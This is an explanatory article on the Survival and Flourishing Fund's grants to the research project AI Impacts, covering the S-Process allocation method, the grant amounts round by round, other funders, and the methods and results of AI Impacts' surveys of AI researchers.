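# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to AI Impacts

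## AI Impacts, the fund, and how a grant is decided

AI Impacts is a small research project in Berkeley, California, that studies when advanced artificial intelligence is likely to arrive and how it will affect the world. It is best known for its surveys of AI researchers. The Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn and a few other donors give money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommended about $1.67 million in grants to AI Impacts over six rounds between 2019 and 2026. SFF uses an unusual procedure to decide how much to recommend, which affects how much a grant reveals about its evaluators' opinion of the grantee.

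### A small project inside a larger charity

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to its own wiki. Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, is still its lead researcher. Christiano, who is better known for his technical work on AI safety, is now listed as a past contributor.

AI Impacts asks how soon AI will reach or surpass the human level, whether progress will speed up as it gets close, and how much warning people will have. It also asks how such systems will affect the economy, whether they will tend to pursue particular goals, and whether anyone can say something meaningful about how present choices affect the distant outcome. It describes public discussion of these matters as "highly fragmented and of limited credibility". In response, it publishes web pages, each on one issue or body of evidence, which the staff intend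 to keep revising as disagreements come up. It writes for AI researchers, policy-makers and philanthropists who fund AI research, so its intended readers include the donors behind SFF.

AI Impacts began with little money. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to last until September 2015, and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, for the following year. Together they covered one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

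The staff has since grown and shrunk again. In October 2023 the wiki listed four full-time employees: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger. The project's website now lists all four among its eighteen past contributors. Grace is the only current researcher listed, and Caitlin Elizondo and Jimmy Rintjema provide support.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) pays its grants for AI Impacts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI and houses the project. SFF calls MIRI the "receiving charity", meaning the registered charity that takes a grant on a project's behalf. The arrangement exists for legal reasons. SFF's rules for its 2026 rounds require a nonprofit applicant to have charity status or work under a host or fiscal sponsor that has it. Public donations to AI Impacts also go through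 MIRI. Online donations are automatically flagged for the project, and AI Impacts asks people who send a cheque to write its name on the memo line so that MIRI knows whom the money is for. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, has also supported the project through MIRI.

A grant to AI Impacts is therefore separate from SFF's support for MIRI's own work. MIRI has its own entry, for instance, in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The stated purpose of the 2023 and 2026 grants to AI Impacts was "General support of AI Impacts", so the project can decide how to spend them.

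### A fund that recommends and donors who pay

SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, organises their evaluation and publishes recommendations. Donors then supply the money. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded that charity, set SFF up with Tallinn's support and helped develop its evaluation procedure.

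Much of SFF's money is in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor to such a fund gives the money permanently to the host charity and keeps only the right to advise on where it goes. Other grants pass through similar accounts elsewhere, or through Survival and Flourishing Corp, a related company that also develops the evaluation software. SFF warns that some recommendations may never become grants if the donor finds them too difficult to arrange.

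The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed $2.01 million in its first round, in late 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. It expects to distribute $63.64 million in the main round of 2026, more than twice the top of its own estimate. SFF calls the donors whose money a round allocates its Funders. Tallinn has been the main Funder. The Future of Life Institute joined him in the second half of 2023, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined in 2026.

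Tallinn, best known as one of the engineers behind Skype, has long cared most about existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), a transcript, introduces him as someone who has put his own money into studying it. AI is prominent in his more recent giving. He has committed at least $5 million to a prize for leading AI companies that begin inspecting one another's security before they deploy new systems. SFF gives its evaluators his written priorities as guidance, but they can and sometimes do support work outside those areas. In 2026 he also agreed to fund separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

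### From application to recommendation

SFF calls its procedure the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", and changes the details from round to round. Organisations apply through a form that is open all year, though the deadline for the 2026 main round was April 22. Earlier grantees have to reapply each time, and because the evaluators change, the new ones may view their work quite differently.

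The same form automatically requests a Speculation Grant, which an organisation can receive before the round is over. Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, each have a budget and decide individually which requests to approve. Most organisations get the money within a month of approval.

A Speculation Grant is also the normal way into the round, because it guarantees that the evaluators will consider the application. Without one, an application is considered only if an evaluator adds it by hand, which rarely happens. According to SFF, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. This figure covers only evaluated applications, so it doesn't show how likely an applicant is to receive a Speculation Grant.

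Under the rules in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, Speculators' budgets rise or fall with the value that the S-Process later assigns to their grants, which gives them a reason to choose well. The fund cautions in its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* that these grants may not align with its long-term vision, because individuals choose them and no committee speaks for the fund as a whole.

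A Speculation Grant works as an advance. If the round ends with a larger recommendation, SFF subtracts the grant from it. If the recommendation is smaller, the organisation gets only the Speculation Grant. The announcement by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) for the second half of that year has examples of both. AI Impacts had a Speculation Grant of $72,000 and a recommendation of $179,000 from Tallinn's money, which left $107,000 to pay. The Topos Institute had a Speculation Grant of $70,000 and a recommendation of $4,000, so its total stayed at $70,000.

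The Recommenders, whom SFF invites together with the Funders, do the main evaluation. There were six in the second half of 2023 and twelve in 2025, three of them anonymous. They must skim every application that holds a Speculation Grant, but SFF does not ask them to evaluate each one fully, because their time is limited. A low value from a Recommender may therefore reflect either a considered judgement or a quick look.

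For each application, a Recommender specifies a marginal value function, which describes how much good each additional sum of money would do. The value usually falls as the total rises. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a project's only researcher employed, while the next might pay for an assistant whose work matters less. A score out of ten would show which organisation a Recommender prefers, but not when to stop funding it and move on to the next.

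An algorithm converts these functions into a table of grants. It takes the Recommenders in turn and allocates some of each one's money to the application where the next sum would do the most good, according to that Recommender's function. It repeats this until the money runs out.

The first table is a draft. The Recommenders meet to discuss their evaluations, choosing topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. They revise their functions and run the calculation again. Their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting.

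The Funder evaluates the Recommenders in much the same way as the Recommenders evaluate the applicants. The Funder specifies a value function for deferring to each Recommender's judgement, and these functions determine how much money each Recommender allocates. In the 2023 and 2025 rounds, Funders could also adjust the final amounts. Funders do not have to follow the result, and they can make grants that the S-Process did not endorse. In 2023 the process arrived at $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already awarded the group $1 million on his own initiative.

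The word "simulation" refers to the many delegations that Recommenders and Funders can try out with the same set of functions. SFF can also use these functions to work out what a bigger budget would have funded. It reran the 2025 calculation for *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), once with an extra $5 million and once with an extra $15 million. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have received another $220,000 in the smaller scenario and $1.21 million in the larger.

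### What one enthusiast can do

An invented example shows why the turn-taking matters. Anna and Ben are Recommenders with $100,000 each to allocate between two applicants, X and Y. The table gives the value each Recommender puts on successive sums of $100,000.

| | X, first sum | X, second sum | Y, first sum | Y, second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
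| Average | 5 | 4.5 | 7 | 6 |

Anna puts her $100,000 into X, which she values at 10, and Ben puts his into Y, which he values at 8. Each organisation gets $100,000, and the outcome would be the same if Ben went first.

If they pool the $200,000 and follow the averages, the first $100,000 goes to Y, because 7 is more than 5. The second $100,000 also goes to Y, because 6 is more than 5. X gets nothing, even though Anna values each $100,000 for X more highly than Ben values any grant.

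The Funder's view of the two Recommenders can change the result just as much. A Funder who trusted only Anna would let her allocate the full $200,000. She would give it all to X, because she values a second sum to X at 9 and a first sum to Y at only 6. If Ben allocated all the money, it would go to Y.

SFF acknowledges in its announcements that the S-Process generally favours "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that all of them are excited about, so the recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion. In the example, X's grant is good evidence that Anna thought X was the best use of her money, but no evidence that Ben agreed, and he would have given X nothing.

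There is a reasonable case for this system in a field where well-informed people disagree about what is useful, because a project that one evaluator understands unusually well can get money without winning over everyone else. But one evaluator's mistake can also get funded, because colleagues who see no value in the project can argue against it and spend elsewhere but can't veto it. Recommenders who object strongly can publicly disendorse a grant, which SFF then marks with an asterisk. In 2025, SFF recommended $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio despite at least two disendorsements. No grant in the second half of 2023 had an asterisk, including AI Impacts'. The lack of an asterisk is weak evidence of approval, since a Recommender who merely thinks a project is useless has no need to disendorse it.

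SFF introduced some averaging in the 2025 round by adding a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant that allocates money using the equally weighted average of all the real Recommenders' functions. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in the round, or about a tenth. If a Synthetic Mean Recommender with another $100,000 were added to Anna and Ben's round, the extra money would go to Y, and X would keep what Anna gave it.

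The 2025 figures include grants of both kinds. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated average. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, a research group that also works on AI safety, had a recommendation of $1.01 million. Nearly all of that came from the three Recommenders on a specialised "Freedom Track", and none came from the average.

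SFF's managers also influence which grants are possible, so an applicant can fail for reasons unrelated to any Recommender's numbers. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, complained in the *Podcast: Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF has been "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows. He was arguing for a rival system at the time, and he runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which has received several SFF grants.

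SFF's published figures for AI Impacts in 2023 and 2026 divide the money by Funder, not by Recommender. They therefore don't show whether the Recommenders broadly agreed that the project deserved support, or whether one valued it highly while the others preferred to spend their money elsewhere.

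## The grants round by round, and the other money

SFF recommended $1,671,000 for AI Impacts over six rounds, all of it as general support. The amounts below come from the list of recommendations on SFF's home page. SFF names each round after its year and quarter or half-year, so 2021-H1 means the first half of 2021. The last two columns compare the grants with the total SFF announced for each round.

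| Round | Source of the money | Total for AI Impacts | Whole round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | SFF's own donor-advised fund, $70,000 | $70,000 | $2.01 million | 3.5% |
| 2020-H1 | Jaan Tallinn, $40,000; Jed McCaleb, $20,000 | $60,000 | $1.82 million | 3.3% |
| 2021-H1 | Tallinn, $221,000; McCaleb, $82,000 | $303,000 | $9.76 million | 3.1% |
| 2022-H2 | Tallinn, $546,000 | $546,000 | $10 million | 5.5% |
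| 2023-H2 | Tallinn, $179,000; Future of Life Institute, $162,000 | $341,000 | $9.16 million | 3.7% |
| 2026 | Tallinn, $112,000; Dustin Moskovitz, $239,000 | $351,000 | $63.64 million | 0.6% |

Tallinn is listed as the funder of $1,098,000 of this, or 66%. His real share is probably nearer 70%, because SFF's starting money, which funded the 2019 grant, also came from him. McCaleb, a programmer who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, accounts for $102,000.

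The smaller Funders sometimes gave AI Impacts a much larger share of their money than Tallinn did. In 2021-H1, McCaleb made seven grants totalling $243,000, and the largest, about a third of the total, went to AI Impacts. Tallinn's grant to the project in the same round was about 2% of his total. Both men drew on the same six Recommenders, so the difference must come from how far each trusted particular Recommenders or from the final adjustments SFF allowed Funders to make, but SFF's figures don't show which.

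### Reading the amounts

The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $2.01 million for 2019-Q4, but the grants on its list for that round add up to only $920,000. AI Impacts received 7.6% of the listed total.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's headline total for 2023-H2 was $21.29 million. The table uses only the $9.16 million that the S-Process itself recommended. The rest was $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own evaluators and with Tallinn as its largest Funder, and $2.51 million that SFF and Tallinn had already paid out beyond what the S-Process went on to recommend. Lightspeed gave AI Impacts nothing. AI Impacts' share of the headline total would be 1.6%. Tallinn's $179,000 includes the $72,000 Speculation Grant.

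The 2022 grant, $546,000, was the largest. Of the 28 grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), only those to the Alignment Research Center, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Topos Institute were larger. It came at the end of a year in which AI Impacts had grown from two full-time staff to seven, according to a year-end update by Stewart and Grace (2022). AI Impacts had about $662,000 in hand and expected it to last five to eight months, which implies spending of $83,000 to $132,000 a month. At that rate, the SFF grant would pay for roughly four to six and a half months. AI Impacts was looking for another $395,000 to $895,000 to get through 2023.

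The 2026 grant of $351,000 is AI Impacts' second largest in dollars but by far its smallest as a share of the round. It was slightly larger than the 2023 grant, while the round had grown about sevenfold. Other groups that study the course of AI received more in 2026: $646,000 for Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, and $1,305,000 for the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts. Since 2025, SFF has made some awards as matching pledges, which a group receives only if it raises money elsewhere, but AI Impacts' grant came entirely without conditions.

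All these figures are recommendations, which don't always become grants. There is good evidence that the largest was paid, since Stewart and Grace thanked Tallinn for a $546,000 grant he "just gave us". The 2023 Speculation Grant was also paid before its round ended. The 2026 money is the least certain because it is recent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce that round's results in September 2026, and still describes the total as what it expects to distribute.

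### The missing years

SFF lists no grants to AI Impacts in 2024 or 2025 and gives no reason. The list contains only successful applicants, so it does not show whether AI Impacts applied. The project may have skipped those rounds, failed to get a Speculation Grant, or reached the Recommenders and lost out to other applicants.

AI Impacts appears in six of the thirteen general rounds on the list. It had already missed 2019-Q3, 2020-H2, 2021-H2, 2022-H1 and 2023-H1. When SFF ran two rounds a year, a missed round meant a six-month wait. SFF moved to one main round a year in 2024, so missing two in a row left a much longer gap.

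SFF continued to support forecasting, so a loss of interest in it is an unlikely explanation. SFF recommended $505,000 for the AI Futures Project in 2024 and $1,535,000 in 2025, plus a matching pledge of $500,000. In 2025 it also recommended $750,000 for Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. AI Impacts may have needed SFF's money less in those years, because another funder had given it a two-year grant in 2023. The dates fit, but nobody at SFF or AI Impacts has given this as the reason.

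### A Recommender whose own project was in the round

Katja Grace was one of the six Recommenders in 2021-H1, when SFF recommended $303,000 for AI Impacts, which she co-founded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists her with Ben Hoskin, Oliver Habryka and Adam Marblestone. The other two chose to stay anonymous.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has also served as a Recommender, wrote that Recommenders in his round had to declare any conflict of interest and could not join the discussion of the group concerned or direct money to it. If the same rule applied in 2021-H1, Grace could not have directed money to AI Impacts, and the $303,000 reflects the judgement of the other five Recommenders and the two Funders. But the 2021-H1 announcement does not include a conflict rule or mention that Grace had a stake in one of the grantees.

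Even a strict rule would leave a conflicted Recommender some indirect influence, because each Recommender has limited money and a project becomes less attractive to the others once someone has funded it. If Grace and a colleague both liked a third organisation and Grace funded it, the colleague would have more left to spend on AI Impacts. This could happen without Grace intending it, and it would be very hard to prevent in a system where people who run projects evaluate their peers.

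Such overlaps were part of how SFF worked, since people who know a small field well enough to judge it tend to work in it. Habryka's was larger than Grace's. He leads the team behind LessWrong, an online forum that was recommended for $1,055,000, the second-largest amount in 2021-H1.

Each Recommender in this round could also veto the group's endorsement of any grant, and SFF would then leave that grant off the announcement. AI Impacts is on it, so none of the six used a veto against the project. This is somewhat better evidence than the lack of an asterisk in later rounds, because a veto changed the published result. But a Funder could still make a vetoed grant, and a Recommender who thought a project mediocre had little reason to block it.

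The grant amounts don't suggest that Grace's presence on the 2021 panel helped AI Impacts. Its 2021 grant was five times as large as its 2020-H1 grant, but the round's total had grown slightly more, so AI Impacts' share fell from 3.3% to 3.1%. Its best result came in 2022-H2, when Grace was not among the three Recommenders SFF named. Comparing a few rounds can't rule out a modest effect, since nobody knows what AI Impacts would have received in 2021 with a different panel.

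SFF's announcement gives only the amounts by Funder. It doesn't show who valued AI Impacts highly in 2021, whether Grace entered any value for it, or whether she left the room when the others discussed it. The Recommenders' own figures could largely settle these questions, and SFF allows Recommenders to publish their first and final inputs, provided that they protect anonymous colleagues and applicants' privacy.

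### The other funders

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has given almost as much as SFF. By November 2025 it had listed six grants to AI Impacts, totaling $1,511,893.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | $32,000 | General support |
| 2018 | $100,000 | General support over two years |
| November 2020 | $50,000 | General support |
| June 2022 | $364,893 | General support |
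| August 2023 | $345,000 | Expert survey on progress in AI |
| 2023 | $620,000 | General support over two years |

The early grants were small. Open Philanthropy made the 2018 one as a "discretionary grant", according to the copy of the grant's description on Longterm Wiki. The 2022 grant was much larger, but Stewart and Grace described it as three months of support. The $620,000 Open Philanthropy gave in 2023 is the largest single grant to AI Impacts from either funder, though it was spread over two years, at $310,000 a year.

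From 2019 to 2021, SFF recommended $433,000, while Open Philanthropy made one new grant of $50,000 and the last of its 2018 funding was running out. In 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts ran two large surveys, Open Philanthropy gave $1,329,893 and SFF recommended $887,000. By the end of 2022, SFF had recommended more in total than Open Philanthropy had given. Open Philanthropy's total passed SFF's with its two grants in 2023, and SFF's became the larger again with the 2026 grant.

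The two sources also overlap, and AI Impacts has depended heavily on the fortunes of Tallinn and of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and Moskovitz supplied over two thirds of SFF's 2026 grant. If Good Ventures paid for all six of the Open Philanthropy grants, the couple has given about $1.75 million, well above Tallinn's contribution through SFF.

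EA Funds gave a further $75,000. It pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Together with the money from SFF and Open Philanthropy, this comes to about $3.26 million, 51% of it recommended by SFF. The total excludes individual donations and the small grants of 2015.

It also leaves out a $250,000 grant, intended for the 2022 survey of AI researchers, that appears in the published grants of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, after the survey had finished, and Stewart and Grace reported that the money never arrived.

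### Who paid for which survey

SFF played no part in the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI, because it did not exist until 2019. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers completed the survey between May 3 and June 28, 2016. Open Philanthropy made its first grant in December 2016, too late for the survey itself, though the money may have helped with the writing-up. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant paid for a part-time researcher during the months of the survey. Respondents received a financial reward, but the dates alone don't show who paid for it.

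The 2022 survey has the most complicated finances. AI Impacts ran it from June to August, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), expecting money from the Future Fund. Paying the participants cost around $30,000, or about $41 for each of the 738 respondents. When the grant did not arrive, AI Impacts had to pay that cost itself, and in December it publicly asked whether anyone would like to cover it. Stewart and Grace still credited the former Future Fund team with "substantial encouragement in making the survey happen".

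Open Philanthropy's grant of June 2022 is the most likely source of the salaries for this survey, because it supported the organisation for about three months at around the right time, though it was formally for general support. SFF's $303,000 from 2021 may also have kept the project going while the staff prepared. SFF's $546,000 can't have been the reason the survey took place, because Stewart and Grace were describing that money as new in December, months after the last responses. But it was unrestricted, so AI Impacts could have used it to cover the shortfall left by the Future Fund.

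Open Philanthropy awarded $345,000 specifically for the 2023 survey in August 2023. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says the amount "was updated in March 2024" but doesn't give the earlier figure. A large part of the money went to respondents. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace writes of paying $100,000 to reduce the bias that arises when some kinds of people don't respond, and of having to send $50 to 2,000 people in many countries.

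SFF also helped fund this survey. The funding statement in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) lists both Open Philanthropy and SFF. This is the clearest link between SFF's money and a particular piece of AI Impacts' work, but the statement gives no amounts and does not identify the grant. The $546,000 from 2022 was available for the preparations, and some of the $341,000 from 2023-H2 could have paid for the analysis and the lengthy publication process.

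Grace led a fourth survey in 2024, but its results had not come out by October 2025. SFF lists no grant to the project for 2024. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant covered at least part of that period, and money left over from SFF's 2023 grant may have helped. In the FAQ, Grace responds to the charge that the surveys might be slanted to please donors by writing that "it has been easy to find funding for this kind of work". Her point was that AI Impacts had little need to court donors. The remark fits the $345,000 of 2023 better than it fits December 2022, when she and Stewart were still looking for someone to cover $30,000 in payments to survey respondents.

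## The surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do particular tasks, when they will be able to do everything, and whether that would be good for humanity. Grace and her co-authors kept almost all the questions the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023 to compare the answers.

### Whom AI Impacts asked

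Some earlier surveys drew on small or unusual groups. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported 170 answers, over 40% of them from people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence. Grace's team instead surveyed ordinary working researchers. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 people who had published at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 answered (21%). In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 randomly chosen researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 738 answered (17%). In 2023 it added two general AI conferences, another machine learning conference and a journal, and received 2,778 answers from 18,459 working email addresses (15%).

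The team had rewarded respondents before, and in 2023 it tested whether payment affected the response rate, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the group first offered nothing.

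Each respondent answers only some of the questions. In 2023, each person saw four of the 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. The software also randomly chose which wording of some questions each person saw. If two random groups give very different answers to logically equivalent questions, the wording is probably the cause. Much of the best evidence against taking the surveys' numbers literally comes from comparing these groups.

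### From three answers to a date

The most quoted result is the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts calculates the single date it publishes from survey answers, rather than asking respondents for it directly. Two hypothetical respondents can illustrate the calculation.

Carla gets the "fixed-probabilities" framing. She has to say in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and she answers 10, 20 and 40 years. David gets the "fixed-years" framing. He has to give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and he answers 1%, 3% and 10%.

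Either way, AI Impacts has three pairs of a year and a probability for each person. It treats them as points on a graph and finds the closest-fitting curve from a standard family (the gamma distribution), whose curves start at zero and climb towards 100%. Then it averages everybody's curves, year by year. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Suppose the curves fit Carla's and David's answers exactly. After 40 years, her curve is at 90% and his is at 10%, so the average is 50% and the joint forecast is "HLMI in 40 years". Neither of them believes this, since Carla expects even odds in 20 years and David's curve would take more than a century to reach 50%. The real respondents' forecasts also varied. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates put the 50% point 30 years away, while those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away.

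In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgement calls, and he prefers to show the range of opinion. When he combined the answers about tasks with those about jobs, the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The two framings give different results, although they should give the same one. If Carla had been in David's group, she should have answered 10%, 50% and 90%, because her dates imply those probabilities. But in 2023, people asked to name years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, while those asked to name probabilities reached it after 34. The fixed-years framing also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which framing produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight, and the published date of 2047 falls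 between the two framings' dates of 2040 and 2057.

### What the researchers expected

The table gives the main results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and from AI Impacts' pages on the surveys. The results show what researchers believed at the time. FAOL stands for full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

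| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment, median | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI, median | not asked | 10% | 10% |
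| AI causes extinction or similar within 100 years, median | not asked | not asked | 5% |

A few of the dates depend on the version. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, then changed it after cleaning the data differently. The journal version of the 2023 paper gives 2136 for FAOL in the 2016 survey.

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before October 2023, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider choice of conferences doesn't seem to be the reason, since respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample. The framing doesn't explain the change either, since even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

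Views on particular tasks shifted much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. The 10% date for HLMI moved only two years earlier. Near dates have less room to move than far ones, which must be part of the reason. Still, researchers seem to have changed their minds more about HLMI than about the tasks leading up to it.

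Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in every edition. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%, down from 48% the year before, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But the median for an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in the two later surveys, and the share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose from 49% to 70%.

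The median probability was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and in 2022, when each had only about 150 answers, AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be noise, or that a more specific story might feel more plausible. The same gap appeared in 2023 with 1,321 and 661 answers, which makes noise a less convincing explanation.

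### Why HLMI and full automation are decades apart

In 2023 the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), down from a gap of 104 years in 2022. Yet a machine that can do every task that a surgeon or a lorry driver does can presumably do the job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Recent versions of both questions tell respondents to consider what is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

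Grace and her co-authors write that they do not know the reason, but they list some differences between the questions that might matter. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to date the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases could have led them to give later dates for FAOL. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or thought about adoption despite the instruction not to.

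*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018 that asked only about tasks humans are paid to do. It distinguished these tasks from jobs, since a system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 99% of such tasks in 50 years, or around 2068. That is close to the HLMI date from the 2016 survey and far from the FAOL date, so asking about tasks may itself produce earlier forecasts. The comparison is imperfect, because the question was about 99% of tasks rather than all of them, and one of the conferences was specifically about human-level AI.

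The 2023 survey also allowed a third, indirect estimate of when AI would reach human-level performance. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to that level their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. But it covers only areas that AI researchers work in, and the hardest jobs to automate may lie outside them.

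The same survey therefore produced two dates for when AI researchers expected machines to match people at everything, 2047 and 2116. News reports that give only 2047 omit the later date, which is the best reason to doubt the earlier one.

### Objections and replies

About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 didn't respond, and those who worry about AI might have been more likely to do so than others. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the topic only vaguely in the invitation. The topic was still easy to guess, because the emails linked to past editions and named some of the organisers.

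The team also used public information to compare 369 people who answered with 589 who did not. Compared with the average person contacted, people in industry were 61% as likely to respond, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. These gaps would bias the results only if the underrepresented groups held different views, and on most measures the groups the team could check did not differ much. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

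Grace and colleagues call the differences between respondents and non-respondents to the 2016 survey small, but non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. A better defence of the survey is that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected HLMI.

None of this measures what the nonrespondents believe, because people with the same job, country and citation count can still differ in how much they care about the subject. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey. But those who had thought about it more gave a higher median chance of extinction, 9% against 5% for those who had thought about it little. Strictly, the survey shows only that roughly 1,000 researchers, fewer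 than 6% of those contacted, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. It would be strange if all the nonrespondents disagreed with them, but the true share could be noticeably lower than 38%.

The objection that answers depend on wording is harder to answer, and Grace and her co-authors mostly concede it. They accept that large framing effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of even the averaged answers. They also cite a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. Grace and her co-authors think that researchers' technical training may protect them from some of this effect, but they didn't test it. They do show that the medians for extremely bad outcomes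 stayed at 5% or 10% across four questions in 2023, though the questions were all fairly similar and none gave examples of rare events.

AI researchers may not be able to forecast AI progress. Experts in politics have done worse than simple extrapolation. Grace and colleagues replied in their 2017 paper that technology often improves at a regular pace over the long run and that an average of many guesses tends to beat a single guess. By 2023 they were more cautious, writing that their respondents had no unusual forecasting skill as far as they knew, and recommending that the results be used alongside hardware trends, economic models and the views of practised forecasters. In Karger's study, "superforecasters", practised forecasters with strong records on other questions, gave a median 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%.

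### How the forecasts have turned out

Levermore (2023) scored some of the 2016 forecasts by judging which tasks had become feasible by February 2023. The forecasts were more accurate than the same dates assigned to the tasks at random, so the researchers had some idea of which areas would advance first. AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. In 2016, for example, they gave a 50% chance that a machine would fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within about six years, but researchers surveyed in 2023 still put this in the future.

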